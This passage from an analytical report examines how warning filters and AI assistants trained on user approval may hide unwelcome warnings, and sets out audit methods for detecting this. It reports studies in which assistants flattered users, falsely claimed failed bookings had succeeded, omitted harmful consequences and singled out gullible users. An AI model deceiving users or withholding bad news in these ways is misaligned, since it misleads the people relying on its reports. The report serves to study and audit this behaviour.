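Calculating a separate penalty for every request would be impractical, so they propose a single penalty that stops agreement from rising on average. For warnings, an average could hide the problem the penalty is meant to solve, because omissions of unwelcome warnings could rise while omissions of routine ones fell by the same amount. The maker would have to measure the two kinds separately.

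Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction on a trained assistant. They cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward used to pick the best of several answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a public assistant becoming more sycophantic involved user ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

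The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things, so OpenAI's account does not establish how much the ratings contributed.

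OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". This can be true even if the ratings also do damage. Suppose 90 of every 100 thumbs-downs mark real faults and the other ten mark unwelcome truths. Training on them would improve most answers, but on subjects where users dislike the truth, nearly all the thumbs-downs could be for accurate answers.

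OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results on its standard tests looked good, but none of those tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a change that wins approval by pleasing people will also do well in them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

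### Assistants trained on simulated users

OpenAI does not mention hidden warnings in its account. An earlier experiment shows more directly how approval can teach an assistant to withhold bad news. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users.

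In one task the user wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking system returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned three ways to avoid reporting it:

- It claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- It tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.
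- It carried on as if it had never tried to book, sometimes by asking for more details.

In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the negative consequences, and users then made the harmful choice more often. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had started with safety training and almost always behaved well at first.

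The assistant could also learn to treat users differently. In simulated conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded this, even when they were only 2 per cent of the total, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent. An assistant that learned to withhold warnings in the same way could have a low overall miss rate while hiding the most warnings from the people who react worst to bad news.

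Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy often showed no increase after this training. Using another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped somewhat, but sometimes led the assistant to learn subtler forms of manipulation.

The experiment shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real users give them. The researchers set up the simulated users to dislike hearing about errors. Williams and colleagues also call the advice task unrealistic, because its users had a good experience after making the harmful choice.

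### What people approve of

Studies with real people have mostly compared agreeable assistants with more independent ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable. The default version had no such instructions. They measured accuracy by having a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer to a factual question. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the assistants and rated it on five-point scales.

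| Assistant | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.64 points higher |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 0.47 points higher |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 0.52 points higher |

The comparisons in the last column adjust for other differences. Before adjustment, average satisfaction was 3.76 for the accuracy-first assistant and 4.41 for the default. People also found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful than the other three and trusted it less than the default.

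These results do not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the study measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, and the policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, had no correct answer. Naveed and Fain also could not separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first assistant expressed disagreement. The strongly agreeable assistant gave in far more often than the default, but its ratings were no better. Training on these ratings would discourage the accuracy-first style but would not clearly make the assistant more agreeable than the default.

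In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) controlled better for tone by giving sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants identical instructions about tone and style. The assistants differed only in how they responded to the user's views. After short conversations with all three, 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. A single vote or rating does not record which of these qualities the person was rewarding.

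*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found a similar preference for sycophantic advice about personal conflicts. Such advice raised people's ratings of the answer's quality by 0.63 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.82. It also made them more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

People reward accuracy when they have no stake in the answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people responses to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Some responses were true, some were invented, and in some cases the AI said only that it was unable to answer. On a five-point scale, people were about 0.75 points more satisfied with true answers than with invented ones. But they were least satisfied when the AI gave no answer, even though they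 recognised that the invented answers were less accurate than the true ones.

In some warnings, the assistant says that it does not know something, for example because the figures are too incomplete for a forecast. Ratings like these would favour an invented forecast over such a warning. Nahar and colleagues found that giving a brief reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with these non-answers from 1.23 to 1.91 when two of the 18 responses were non-answers. When four of the 18 were, the reason made no clear difference.

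### How much of this preference reaches the assistant

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It uses an AI model to find conversations in which Claude might be distorting the user's beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over personal decisions. Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, rather than by inventing facts. All three kinds of conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, though makers do not have to train assistants directly on what users like.

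Ratings were also above average in conversations where the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgement in ways that conflicted with their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Approval therefore fell when users noticed the harm, but people seldom notice that they have come to believe something false, and a missing warning is similarly hard to notice.

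The same researchers then tested whether a reward model would encourage these behaviours. They wrote 360 requests designed to provoke the behaviours, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and selected the best using a standard reward model trained on preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers this way did not make the behaviours much more or less common. The reward model did not reliably correct the problem, though it also lacked the strong preference for these behaviours that raw user ratings would suggest.

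Makers now report progress on sycophancy. In the system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 5, which is no longer its newest model, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both is sensible, because a maker could reduce flattery by making the assistant gloomier. But an assistant can avoid both faults and still leave the one important warning out of a summary, so a buyer needs a separate test for omissions.

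### Agreement is not the same as good news

Sycophancy studies mostly measure what happens when an assistant contradicts something the user believes. The ostrich effect concerns facts that are unpleasant, whether or not the person already believes them. The two often coincide, as when a manager who expects to finish on time receives a forecast of a delay. They come apart in other cases:

| | The answer confirms what the manager expects | The answer contradicts what the manager expects |
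|---|---|---|
| **Good news** | Expects to be on time and learns that the project is on time | Expects a delay and learns that the project is on time |
| **Bad news** | Expects a delay and learns that there will be one | Expects to be on time and learns that there will be a delay |

If people approve of answers that agree with them, a manager who expects a delay is likely to prefer an assistant that predicts one. An assistant trained on this approval would warn pessimists too much and optimists too little. If people instead approve of pleasant news, the same manager is likely to prefer hearing that the project is on time, and the assistant would learn to warn both groups too little.

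Some of the evidence on sycophancy involves assistants agreeing with users' unpleasant beliefs. In some conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, Claude confirmed users' fears that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. The GPT-4o update praised people but also reinforced negative emotions. An assistant that behaves this way will not systematically hide bad news, and may invent some for a user who expects it. High ratings for sycophantic answers are therefore not evidence that people rate unpleasant truths down.

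The setting also differs, because someone who asks an assistant whether their project is late has chosen to find out, unlike an investor who avoids logging in. People who ask such direct questions may be less averse to the answer than average. But someone who asks for a summary of 50 messages has not chosen to see any particular warning in them, so their position is closer to the investor's.

AI assistants resemble filters mainly in how they are trained, because both learn from reactions that reflect both a message's quality and the recipient's feelings about it. Assistants have an advantage over a filter trained only on dismissals, because their makers usually combine several rewards, including some for correctness.

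### How people rate unpleasant truths

A direct test would give people true answers that differ only in how unpleasant they are and compare the ratings. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with AI assistants, but researchers have run similar ones with doctors. Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed 100 people with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes each. In both, an actor playing a doctor spoke to a patient who was not a good candidate for more treatment. One doctor said there were no further treatment options. The other spoke vaguely about possible future treatment if the patient grew stronger. Both made five empathetic statements and used the same body language.

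Viewers rated the more optimistic doctor as more compassionate, with a median score of 15 against 23 on a scale where 0 is best and 50 is worst. They also found him more trustworthy, and 57 of the 100 viewers preferred him. This resembles the dislike of messengers in other experiments, but here the better-liked doctor softened the message by being vague, much as an assistant might.

One doctor's message was blunt and the other's was vaguer and more hopeful, so the experiment did not compare two equally clear statements of the same information. The order of the videos, though irrelevant, also affected the ratings about as much as the message did. Viewers gave whichever doctor they saw second a median score of 14, against 23 for the first.

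The difference was smaller in real consultations. Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of "bad news" and "neutral/good news" on patients' perception*, collected ratings from 186 cancer patients in Sweden. The 31 who had received bad news gave their doctors a median of 44 out of 50 for empathy, compared with 48 from the others. The published test result implies that if we picked one patient at random from each group, the one with bad news would give the lower rating roughly 60 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. If raters preferred answers that omit a warning that often, training at strength 1 would raise the share of such answers from 30 to about 39 per cent.

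That calculation is only an illustration. The patients rated different consultations, whereas someone rating an AI assistant would compare two answers based on the same facts. Tranberg and colleagues also note that doctors may have listened less well while delivering bad news, in which case the lower ratings were partly deserved.

Approval can change once people know the outcome. In *The Effect of Message Content and Clinical Outcome on Patients' Perception*, Tanco, Azhar and colleagues (2017) added a bad medical outcome after messages from two doctors, one more optimistic than the other. Patients then thought less of both doctors and became less likely to choose the more optimistic one for themselves or their families.

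### Who gives the ratings

A paid rater who compares two summaries of someone else's project report has no deadline to miss, so aversion to bad news should influence the rater's choice less than it would influence the project manager's. Shapira and colleagues make a similar prediction about sycophancy, though they have not tested it. They suggest that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception in the question.

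Paid raters have a different weakness. Unless they read the whole report, they cannot know that a summary has left out the delay, and they may prefer that summary because it is shorter and clearer. The simulated travellers in Williams and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation, since they could not see that the booking had failed. Leaving out bad news can therefore earn a high rating even if nobody dislikes hearing it. Replacing users with paid raters would not prevent this unless the raters had the source and the time to check it.

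Paid raters' working conditions may also affect their preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged stress could change which answers raters choose. Raters who work under the same conditions might shift in the same direction, so averaging their choices would not remove the bias. This is still a hypothesis without data. The proposed effect does not depend on whether an answer agrees with the user. If stressed raters do prefer soothing answers, an assistant could learn from their ratings to soften bad news, even though the news does not affect the raters.

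## How to test whether a filter is hiding valid warnings

Most organisations judge a filter by how many warnings people receive, what share they dismiss and how satisfied they are. These figures improve when the filter removes worthless warnings, but also when it removes valid warnings that people dislike. In the invented company of project managers, the number of warnings and the dismissal rate both fell while the filter hid 37 per cent of the valid warnings.

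### The usual measures

Researchers rely on similar figures. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, listed the measures that appeared in 22 systematic reviews of warnings to doctors:

| Measure | Reviews that included it |
|---|---|
| Number of warnings | 12 |
| Share overridden | 10 |
| Share accepted | 10 |
| Share of relevant events that raised a warning, or that raised none | 7 |
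| Whether overrides were appropriate | 3 |

Only the figures in the last two rows require checking whether a warning was needed. Ray and colleagues caution that trying to improve the other figures could lead to dangerous misses. They suggest tracking how often people respond appropriately and treating a lasting fall as a sign of alert fatigue. This measure is better, but it covers only the warnings that people saw.

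According to the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, banks assess their systems for spotting financial crime partly by the number of alerts and the share that lead to a report to the authorities. A bank could raise that share by hiding the cases that are hardest to judge.

### Hidden warnings produce no evidence

A filter that learns from dismissals gets no reaction to a warning it hides. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to medical research from 1983, which showed that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients also get the definitive test.

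*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models the problem mathematically. A lender, for example, accepts applicants who score above a cut-off and finds out only whether those applicants repay. If the lender trains its next model on them alone, that model learns nothing from the rejected applicants.

A filter that learns from dismissals corrects the mistake of showing too many warnings, but not the mistake of hiding too many. Suppose it hides any kind of warning that it expects a manager to dismiss more than 70 per cent of the time. If it estimates 60 per cent and the true rate is 80, the manager keeps seeing and dismissing the warnings, and the estimate soon rises. If it estimates 80 per cent and the true rate is 60, it hides the warnings and the estimate never changes. The estimate may stay at 80 per cent even after a new manager arrives who would read every warning.

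The payments company Stripe met the same difficulty with fraud. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Stripe employee Manapat explains that the company cannot find out whether a customer would have disputed a payment it blocked. A new model trained on the payments that Stripe allowed would mostly learn about the kinds of fraud that the old model missed. Manapat's remedy is to add a little randomness to the live system's decisions so that Stripe can estimate how much fraud the model catches and how often it is right.

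### How long suppression lasts

The best evidence on how long people leave warnings suppressed comes from Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study of Sigma, the public collection of security rules. They compared 8,234 pairs of successive rule versions over nine years, and counted a new exclusion when a change made a rule ignore more activity without making it detect anything new. Maintainers added exclusions more than five times as often as they removed them, and did so across many rules, not only a few noisy ones. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and only 37 ended up wider.

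Most exclusions lasted at least three years. Of the exclusions that maintainers removed, 52 per cent were removed in the first six months and 76 per cent in the first year. One rule gained 27 exclusions, and 24 were still in force at the end. Maintainers had rewritten the other three without changing what they excluded.

Maintainers did not seem to prioritise the exclusions that mattered most, those on rules that are the only ones in the collection to cover a particular method of attack. Of 71 such exclusions, 63 (89 per cent) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86 per cent) on rules with some backup. Chance could easily explain that gap (*p* = 0.49), although 71 exclusions are too few to rule out a modest difference.

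Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it fires, so an exclusion that stops a rule from firing also gives people less reason to review it, but they did not test this explanation. Their method for detecting exclusions was imperfect, and a human check confirmed 48 of 58 cases. The study also covers human decisions in a public rule collection and does not show how many real attacks the exclusions hid. A learned filter that retrains every day could reverse its decisions much faster than the Sigma maintainers did, but only if it gets new evidence about what it hides.

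### The steps of an audit

An organisation can get that evidence by auditing the filter in five steps:

1. Log every hidden warning, with its full text, intended recipient, time, score and the version of the filter that hid it.
2. Choose some of the hidden warnings at random, then review them or release them to their recipients.
3. Have someone other than the recipient judge whether each one was valid.
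4. Calculate the miss rate separately for unwelcome, ambiguous and routine warnings.
5. Compare unwelcome warnings with neutral ones that are equally valid and equally severe.

For an AI assistant that writes summaries, the log has to include the source documents as well as the summaries.

### Sampling the hidden warnings

Lawyers already use a similar test in large lawsuits, where software separates documents that are probably relevant from those that nobody will read. The court's opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* describes checking the discarded pile by taking a random sample and measuring the share of relevant documents, called the elusion rate. The court found the test reasonable and proportionate, according to Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, and any relevant document in the sample would go to the other side. An audit of warnings likewise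 needs to send any valid warning in the sample to someone who can act on it.

Having someone else review a hidden warning takes none of the recipient's attention. Releasing the warning to the recipient takes some, but it also shows whether they would have acted on it and gives the filter a reaction to learn from. Someone else must still judge whether the warning was valid.

The test sample has to cover the full range of warnings the filter hid. Banks use a narrower check called below-the-line testing, which Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes as lowering the alert threshold by a calculated amount and looking for suspicious activity below the original threshold. This works well for finding cases that only just missed the threshold. But a filter trained on dismissals may predict with high confidence that a manager will dismiss a forecast of delay, and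 so score it too far below the threshold for this check to find.

### Judging validity

Judges should not know whether the filter hid a warning or how the recipient reacted. A judge who knows that a pile contains only hidden warnings may expect them all to be worthless and decide borderline cases differently. Organisers can help prevent this by mixing hidden and shown warnings.

The judges also need enough information. Poly and colleagues note that reviews of overridden drug warnings depended entirely on what was in the patients' charts. If the records don't settle the matter, judges should be able to answer "cannot tell". The auditor can then calculate the miss rate twice, counting the undecided warnings first as valid and then as invalid. There may be many undecided warnings, since the person who checked the Sigma exclusions could not decide 27 of 120 cases.

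An AI judge would be cheaper, but the auditor must first test it on cases with known answers. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested five ways of using a language model to investigate 1,247 security warnings, 225 of which came from a staged attack. Each of the five missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack warnings. When their searches found no records of surrounding activity, four of the five dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack warnings, treating the lack of records as a sign of safety.

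A sixth system had one AI agent challenge each proposed decision and another require stronger evidence before closing a warning. It missed only 3.1 per cent of attack warnings and sent 18.4 per cent of all warnings to human analysts. That may be good enough for an audit, but 220 of the 225 attack warnings came from two detection rules, so the system could do worse on other kinds of attack.

### Calculating the miss rate

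The elusion rate is easy to confuse with the miss rate. The elusion rate is the share of hidden warnings that are valid, while the miss rate is the share of valid warnings that are hidden. Calculating the miss rate therefore requires a sample of the warnings that people saw as well. Let *H* and *S* be the numbers of hidden and shown warnings, and let *h* and *s* be the valid shares in the two samples. Then:

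miss rate = (*H* × *h*) / (*H* × *h* + *S* × *s*)

Suppose a filter hides 10,000 warnings in a month and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are valid. Its miss rate, the share of all valid warnings that it hides, also depends on how many of the warnings it shows are valid. If it shows 5,000 warnings and 6 per cent of them, or 300, are valid, the miss rate is 25 per cent. If 38 per cent of them, or 1,900, are valid, the miss rate is 5 per cent. Legal reviewers face the same problem, and *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional body for legal document specialists, advises them to sample the documents they kept as well as those they discarded.

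The target miss rate for security filters in live use is typically below 2 per cent, according to Ndichu and colleagues. A low overall rate can mask a much higher rate in a small group of warnings. Suppose that, of 1,000 valid warnings, 950 are routine and 50 are unwelcome. If the filter hides 5 of the routine ones and 15 of the unwelcome ones, its overall miss rate is 2 per cent, but its miss rate for unwelcome warnings is 30 per cent.

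To calculate separate rates, someone has to sort the warnings without knowing which ones the filter hid. Raters can score how unpleasant each warning would be for its recipient, considering whether it concerns the recipient's own work and whether it implies blame. A warning counts as ambiguous if raters cannot tell from its text whether it is true. The auditor should separately report warnings that are both unwelcome and ambiguous, because people can most easily dismiss these in good faith.

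### How many warnings to review

Finding no valid warnings in a sample is less reassuring than it may seem. If a share *p* of the hidden warnings is valid, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of hidden warnings are valid, a random sample of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing no valid ones. So an auditor who reviews such a sample and finds none valid can say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of all hidden warnings are valid. For other sample sizes with no valid warnings, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

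If the filter hides 10,000 warnings a month, a limit of 1 per cent allows for up to 100 valid ones. To bring that down to 10, the auditor would have to review about 2,600 and find none valid. Reviewing 300 a month for ten months with the same result gives a limit of about 0.1 per cent for the whole period, but that limit applies to the current filter only if the filter and the warnings have changed little in that time.

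A sample that contains some valid warnings also leaves a wide range for the total number hidden. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* describes a case where reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discarded ones. The discarded pile could then contain between 60 and 810 relevant documents, and the review could have missed 1 to 17 per cent of all relevant documents.

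### Sampling more where misses matter most

A simple random sample may contain very few unwelcome warnings. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 hidden warnings are unwelcome and the other 9,500 are routine. A sample of 300 will contain about 15 unwelcome ones. With stratified sampling, the auditor takes a separate random sample from each group, and could choose 150 warnings from each. The table shows how many valid warnings each group could still contain, at 95 per cent confidence, if the reviewers find none in the sample.

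| | Reviewed, simple sample | Could still be valid | Reviewed, stratified sample | Could still be valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome (500 hidden) | 15 | 90 | 150 | 8 |
| Routine (9,500 hidden) | 285 | 100 | 150 | 190 |

For the same amount of work, the stratified sample lowers the limit for unwelcome warnings from 90 to 8 but raises the limit for routine warnings from about 100 to 190. This is a good trade if the audit is meant to find out whether the filter hides bad news.

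The auditor must then weight the results by the size of each group. If six of the 150 unwelcome warnings turn out to be valid and none of the routine ones do, the estimate is 4 per cent of 500, or 20 valid warnings. Applying the raw rate of six in 300 to all 10,000 would give 200, ten times too many. One valid warning among the 150 routine ones would add about 63 to the estimate, because each routine warning in the sample represents about 63 routine warnings.

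Auditors can also sample more heavily where the filter's own scores or a second model suggest that misses are likely. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a similar approach in a Swedish trial. Researchers used AI to score mammograms that had been read as clear, invited people with scores in the top 6.9 per cent, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to either an extra MRI scan or no extra scan. This kind of design finds more misses per scan but doesn't measure misses in the other 93.1 per cent, so an audit should take at least a small random sample from every group.

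Random sampling is unlikely to find very rare dangers. At the Illinois computing centre, one attack set off only one of the 24,921 warnings raised that day. If a filter had hidden all of them, a random review of 300 would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including the one for the attack. For dangers that rare, the auditor has to create test cases.

### Matched pairs

A first step is to compare unwelcome and neutral warnings of equal validity and severity in the audit sample. But the two groups may differ in other ways, for instance if the unwelcome warnings come from a newer detector or arrive at busier times of day.

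Matched pairs remove most of these differences. The auditor writes two versions of a warning that are equally true and serious but differ in how unpleasant they are, and gives both to the filter with the same recipient and history. One version might forecast a three-month delay caused by the manager's own planning, and the other the same delay caused by a supplier. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) used this approach to look for demographic bias. The researchers had language models summarise texts that were identical except for the demographic details of the person described, then hid those details and checked whether the summaries still differed.

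Only pairs in which the filter hides one version and shows the other reveal a preference. Suppose the auditor tests 200 pairs, and the filter hides only the unwelcome version in 30 and only the neutral version in 10. If unpleasantness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about 2 of every 1,000 audits.

To test an AI assistant, the auditor can put each version of the warning in a long report, request several summaries, and count how many include both the length and likelihood of the delay.

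Matched pairs are an imperfect test because changing how unpleasant a warning is usually changes something else about it. For example, a manager can correct their own planning but not a supplier's, so a forecast that blames the manager's planning calls for a different response from one that blames the supplier's. Invented warnings may also look unlike real ones, and a filter can pass the test on every pair the auditor thought of while hiding other kinds of bad news. An auditor can use matched pairs to detect a bias, but not to estimate how many valid warnings the filter hides in practice.

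### On-off periods

Another test is to switch the filter off for some periods, as NYU did by alternating weeks. During those periods, people see every warning, and the auditor can record which ones the filter would have hidden. Comparing periods with the filter on and off shows whether hiding warnings affects what people do and what goes wrong.

If there are enough people, assigning them at random works better, because the groups then go through the same busy weeks. Large trials of this kind are feasible. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials of a filter for offensive posts, with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

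The main weakness is that switching off the filter also brings back the worthless warnings. Overloaded people may then ignore valid warnings they would have read in a shorter list, which makes the filter look less harmful than it is. Habits can also carry over from one period to the next.

Serious harm is usually too rare for a short trial to detect. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1 per cent of cases with the filter off and 1.2 per cent with it on. A trial would need about 43,000 cases in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With fewer cases, a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the filter is safe.

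### Delayed outcomes

The auditor can also wait to see which hidden warnings come true. A forecast that a project will finish late is easy to check once the project ends, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the warning.

Breast screening shows both the value of this method and how long it takes. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, AI sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. If the AI had caused radiologists to miss cancers, more women should later have developed interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI and that interval cancers were 12 per cent less common, although the difference in cancers was not statistically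 significant. The researchers had to wait for those cancers to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier analysis of 80,033 participants, which concerned safety measures such as how many cancers the screening found.

A bad outcome can happen even when there was no valid warning to miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 people with interval cancers. For 82 of these people (69 per cent), the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. Similarly, a project may finish late for reasons that no forecast could have included.

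Acting on a valid warning can make it look false. If a manager reads a forecast of delay and adds staff, the project may finish on time. This mostly affects warnings that the filter showed, so judging by outcomes alone undercounts the valid ones among them and makes the miss rate look too high. An expert can correct for this by examining what was known at the time.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured whether a deployed filter hides unwelcome warnings more often than equally valid neutral ones. The closest work, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), examined 41,331 AI news summaries from three web browsers. On average, 34.8 per cent of articles with negative language received more neutral summaries, while 8.8 per cent of neutral articles received more negative ones. The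 summaries toned down anger in 56.1 per cent of angry articles and added it to 2.3 per cent of the others.

A calmer summary can still contain all the bad news. Xia and colleagues measured accuracy by checking whether the article supported each sentence of the summary, which does not detect omissions. The result was also much weaker for fear, probably the closest of these emotions to a warning. Summaries reduced fear in 21.2 per cent of fearful articles and introduced it in 11.7 per cent of the others. The older models tested in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) showed even less of a pattern. Their summaries of news interviews shifted from neutral to negative almost as often as from negative to neutral.

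A direct test of a deployed filter would use the audit described above. Experts would judge the validity and severity of a random sample of hidden and shown warnings, and other raters would score how unpleasant each one was. The researchers would then compare how often the filter hid valid unwelcome warnings and valid neutral ones of the same severity. They would need about 200 valid warnings of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference if the filter hid 10 per cent of one kind and 20 per cent of the other. If only 7.3 per cent of warnings were valid, as in the Seoul emergency department, the experts would have to judge about 2,700 of each kind to find that many.

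That test would show whether the filter hides more bad news, but not whether it learned to do so from people's aversion. A further experiment could separate the two:

1. For several months, send every warning both to the person responsible for the problem and to an informed colleague with no stake in it, and record their reactions separately.
2. Train two copies of the same filter, one on the reactions of the people responsible and the other on their colleagues' reactions. Set both to hide the same share of warnings.
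3. Run both copies on new warnings that experts have judged for validity and severity.
4. Compare their miss rates for unwelcome and neutral warnings.

Suppose the copy trained on the people responsible hides 30 per cent of valid unwelcome warnings and the other copy hides 12 per cent. For valid neutral warnings, the figures are 11 and 10 per cent. The people responsible may be busier or know more than their colleagues, but that should affect neutral warnings as well. Subtracting the one-point gap for neutral warnings from the 18-point gap for unwelcome ones leaves 17 points that probably come from having a stake in the news. Some of those points could still be due to workload rather than feelings, because bad news about a person's own project often gives them more to do. The raters should also score how much work each warning would create, so the researchers can compare warnings that demand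 the same amount.

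## How to use dismissals without hiding unwelcome warnings

A dismissal is good enough evidence for postponing a warning, but far too weak for hiding all similar warnings. Suppose a manager closes a forecast of delay during a meeting. Showing it again at four o'clock does little harm, even if the filter has misread the manager. But if the filter stops showing such forecasts, it gets no further reactions that could correct the mistake.

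### What a dismissal may change

The table lists five changes and the evidence a designer should ask for before each. The requirements are a judgement based on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone would notice it.

| Change | Evidence to require | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A few dismissals at similar moments | The warning arrives late |
| Wording | A test that readers still grasp how serious the problem is | The reader underestimates the problem |
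| Grouping | Signs that the warnings share a cause | A serious warning gets lost among trivial ones |
| Rank | Dismissals plus a separate estimate of severity | The warning sinks to a part of the list that nobody reads |
| Whether the warning appears | An audit sample that shows an acceptable miss rate for that kind of warning | Nobody sees the warning |

Grouping warnings can save a lot of reading without removing any. *SWIRL* (Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim, 2025) describes a tool for programmers who review warnings from bug-finding software. As a programmer marks warnings as interesting or uninteresting, the tool looks for rules that cover as many of the uninteresting ones as possible and none of the interesting ones. One rule might cover every warning from the same part of the program. The tool lists matching warnings under each rule and deletes none. With the tool, the fourteen participants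 were more confident in describing what uninteresting warnings had in common than they were with a plain list (3.4 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). The study did not test whether they overlooked real faults. A programmer can mark a whole group as uninteresting at once, so one hasty decision can dismiss dozens of warnings.

Hospitals can also use dismissals to identify warnings to hide, provided that someone checks the suggestions. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Siru Liu and colleagues trained a model on two years of staff reactions and turned its predictions into readable rules. One rule was that staff are less likely to accept a breast screening reminder for a hospice patient. Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that the hospital later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Those 96 changes would have removed 9.3 per cent of nearly 3 million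 warnings. The other 1,631 suggestions were not necessarily wrong, but a system that applied every suggestion automatically would have made 17 unsupported changes for each supported one. Some dismissals stemmed from problems with staffing, training or working practices, which hiding the warnings would not have fixed.

### Asking for a reason

A stated reason lets the system respond in a more suitable way than hiding the warning:

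- **"Not now."** Show it again later that day.
- **"I already know."** Stay silent until the situation changes.
- **"Not my job."** Send it to the right person.
- **"This is wrong."** Ask someone to check, and correct the detector if the recipient is right.
- **"I don't want warnings like this."** Treat it as a request about future warnings, and check who else would be affected.

Answering the question takes the recipient a few seconds each time, and people who see it too often may type nonsense, as staff at two Saudi hospitals did. Designers should therefore ask only about warnings where a wrong dismissal could do serious harm, and ask for something that another person can verify. Even then, a menu will not reveal many of the dismissals people make because a warning is unwelcome.

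### Categories that dismissals cannot hide

A designer can also list kinds of warning that no number of dismissals will hide. Greptile's code reviewer does this for security vulnerabilities, memory leaks, infinite loops, null pointer exceptions (errors from using a value that does not exist) and missing checks on user input. It can still hide comments about formatting, naming and code organisation if users ignore them.

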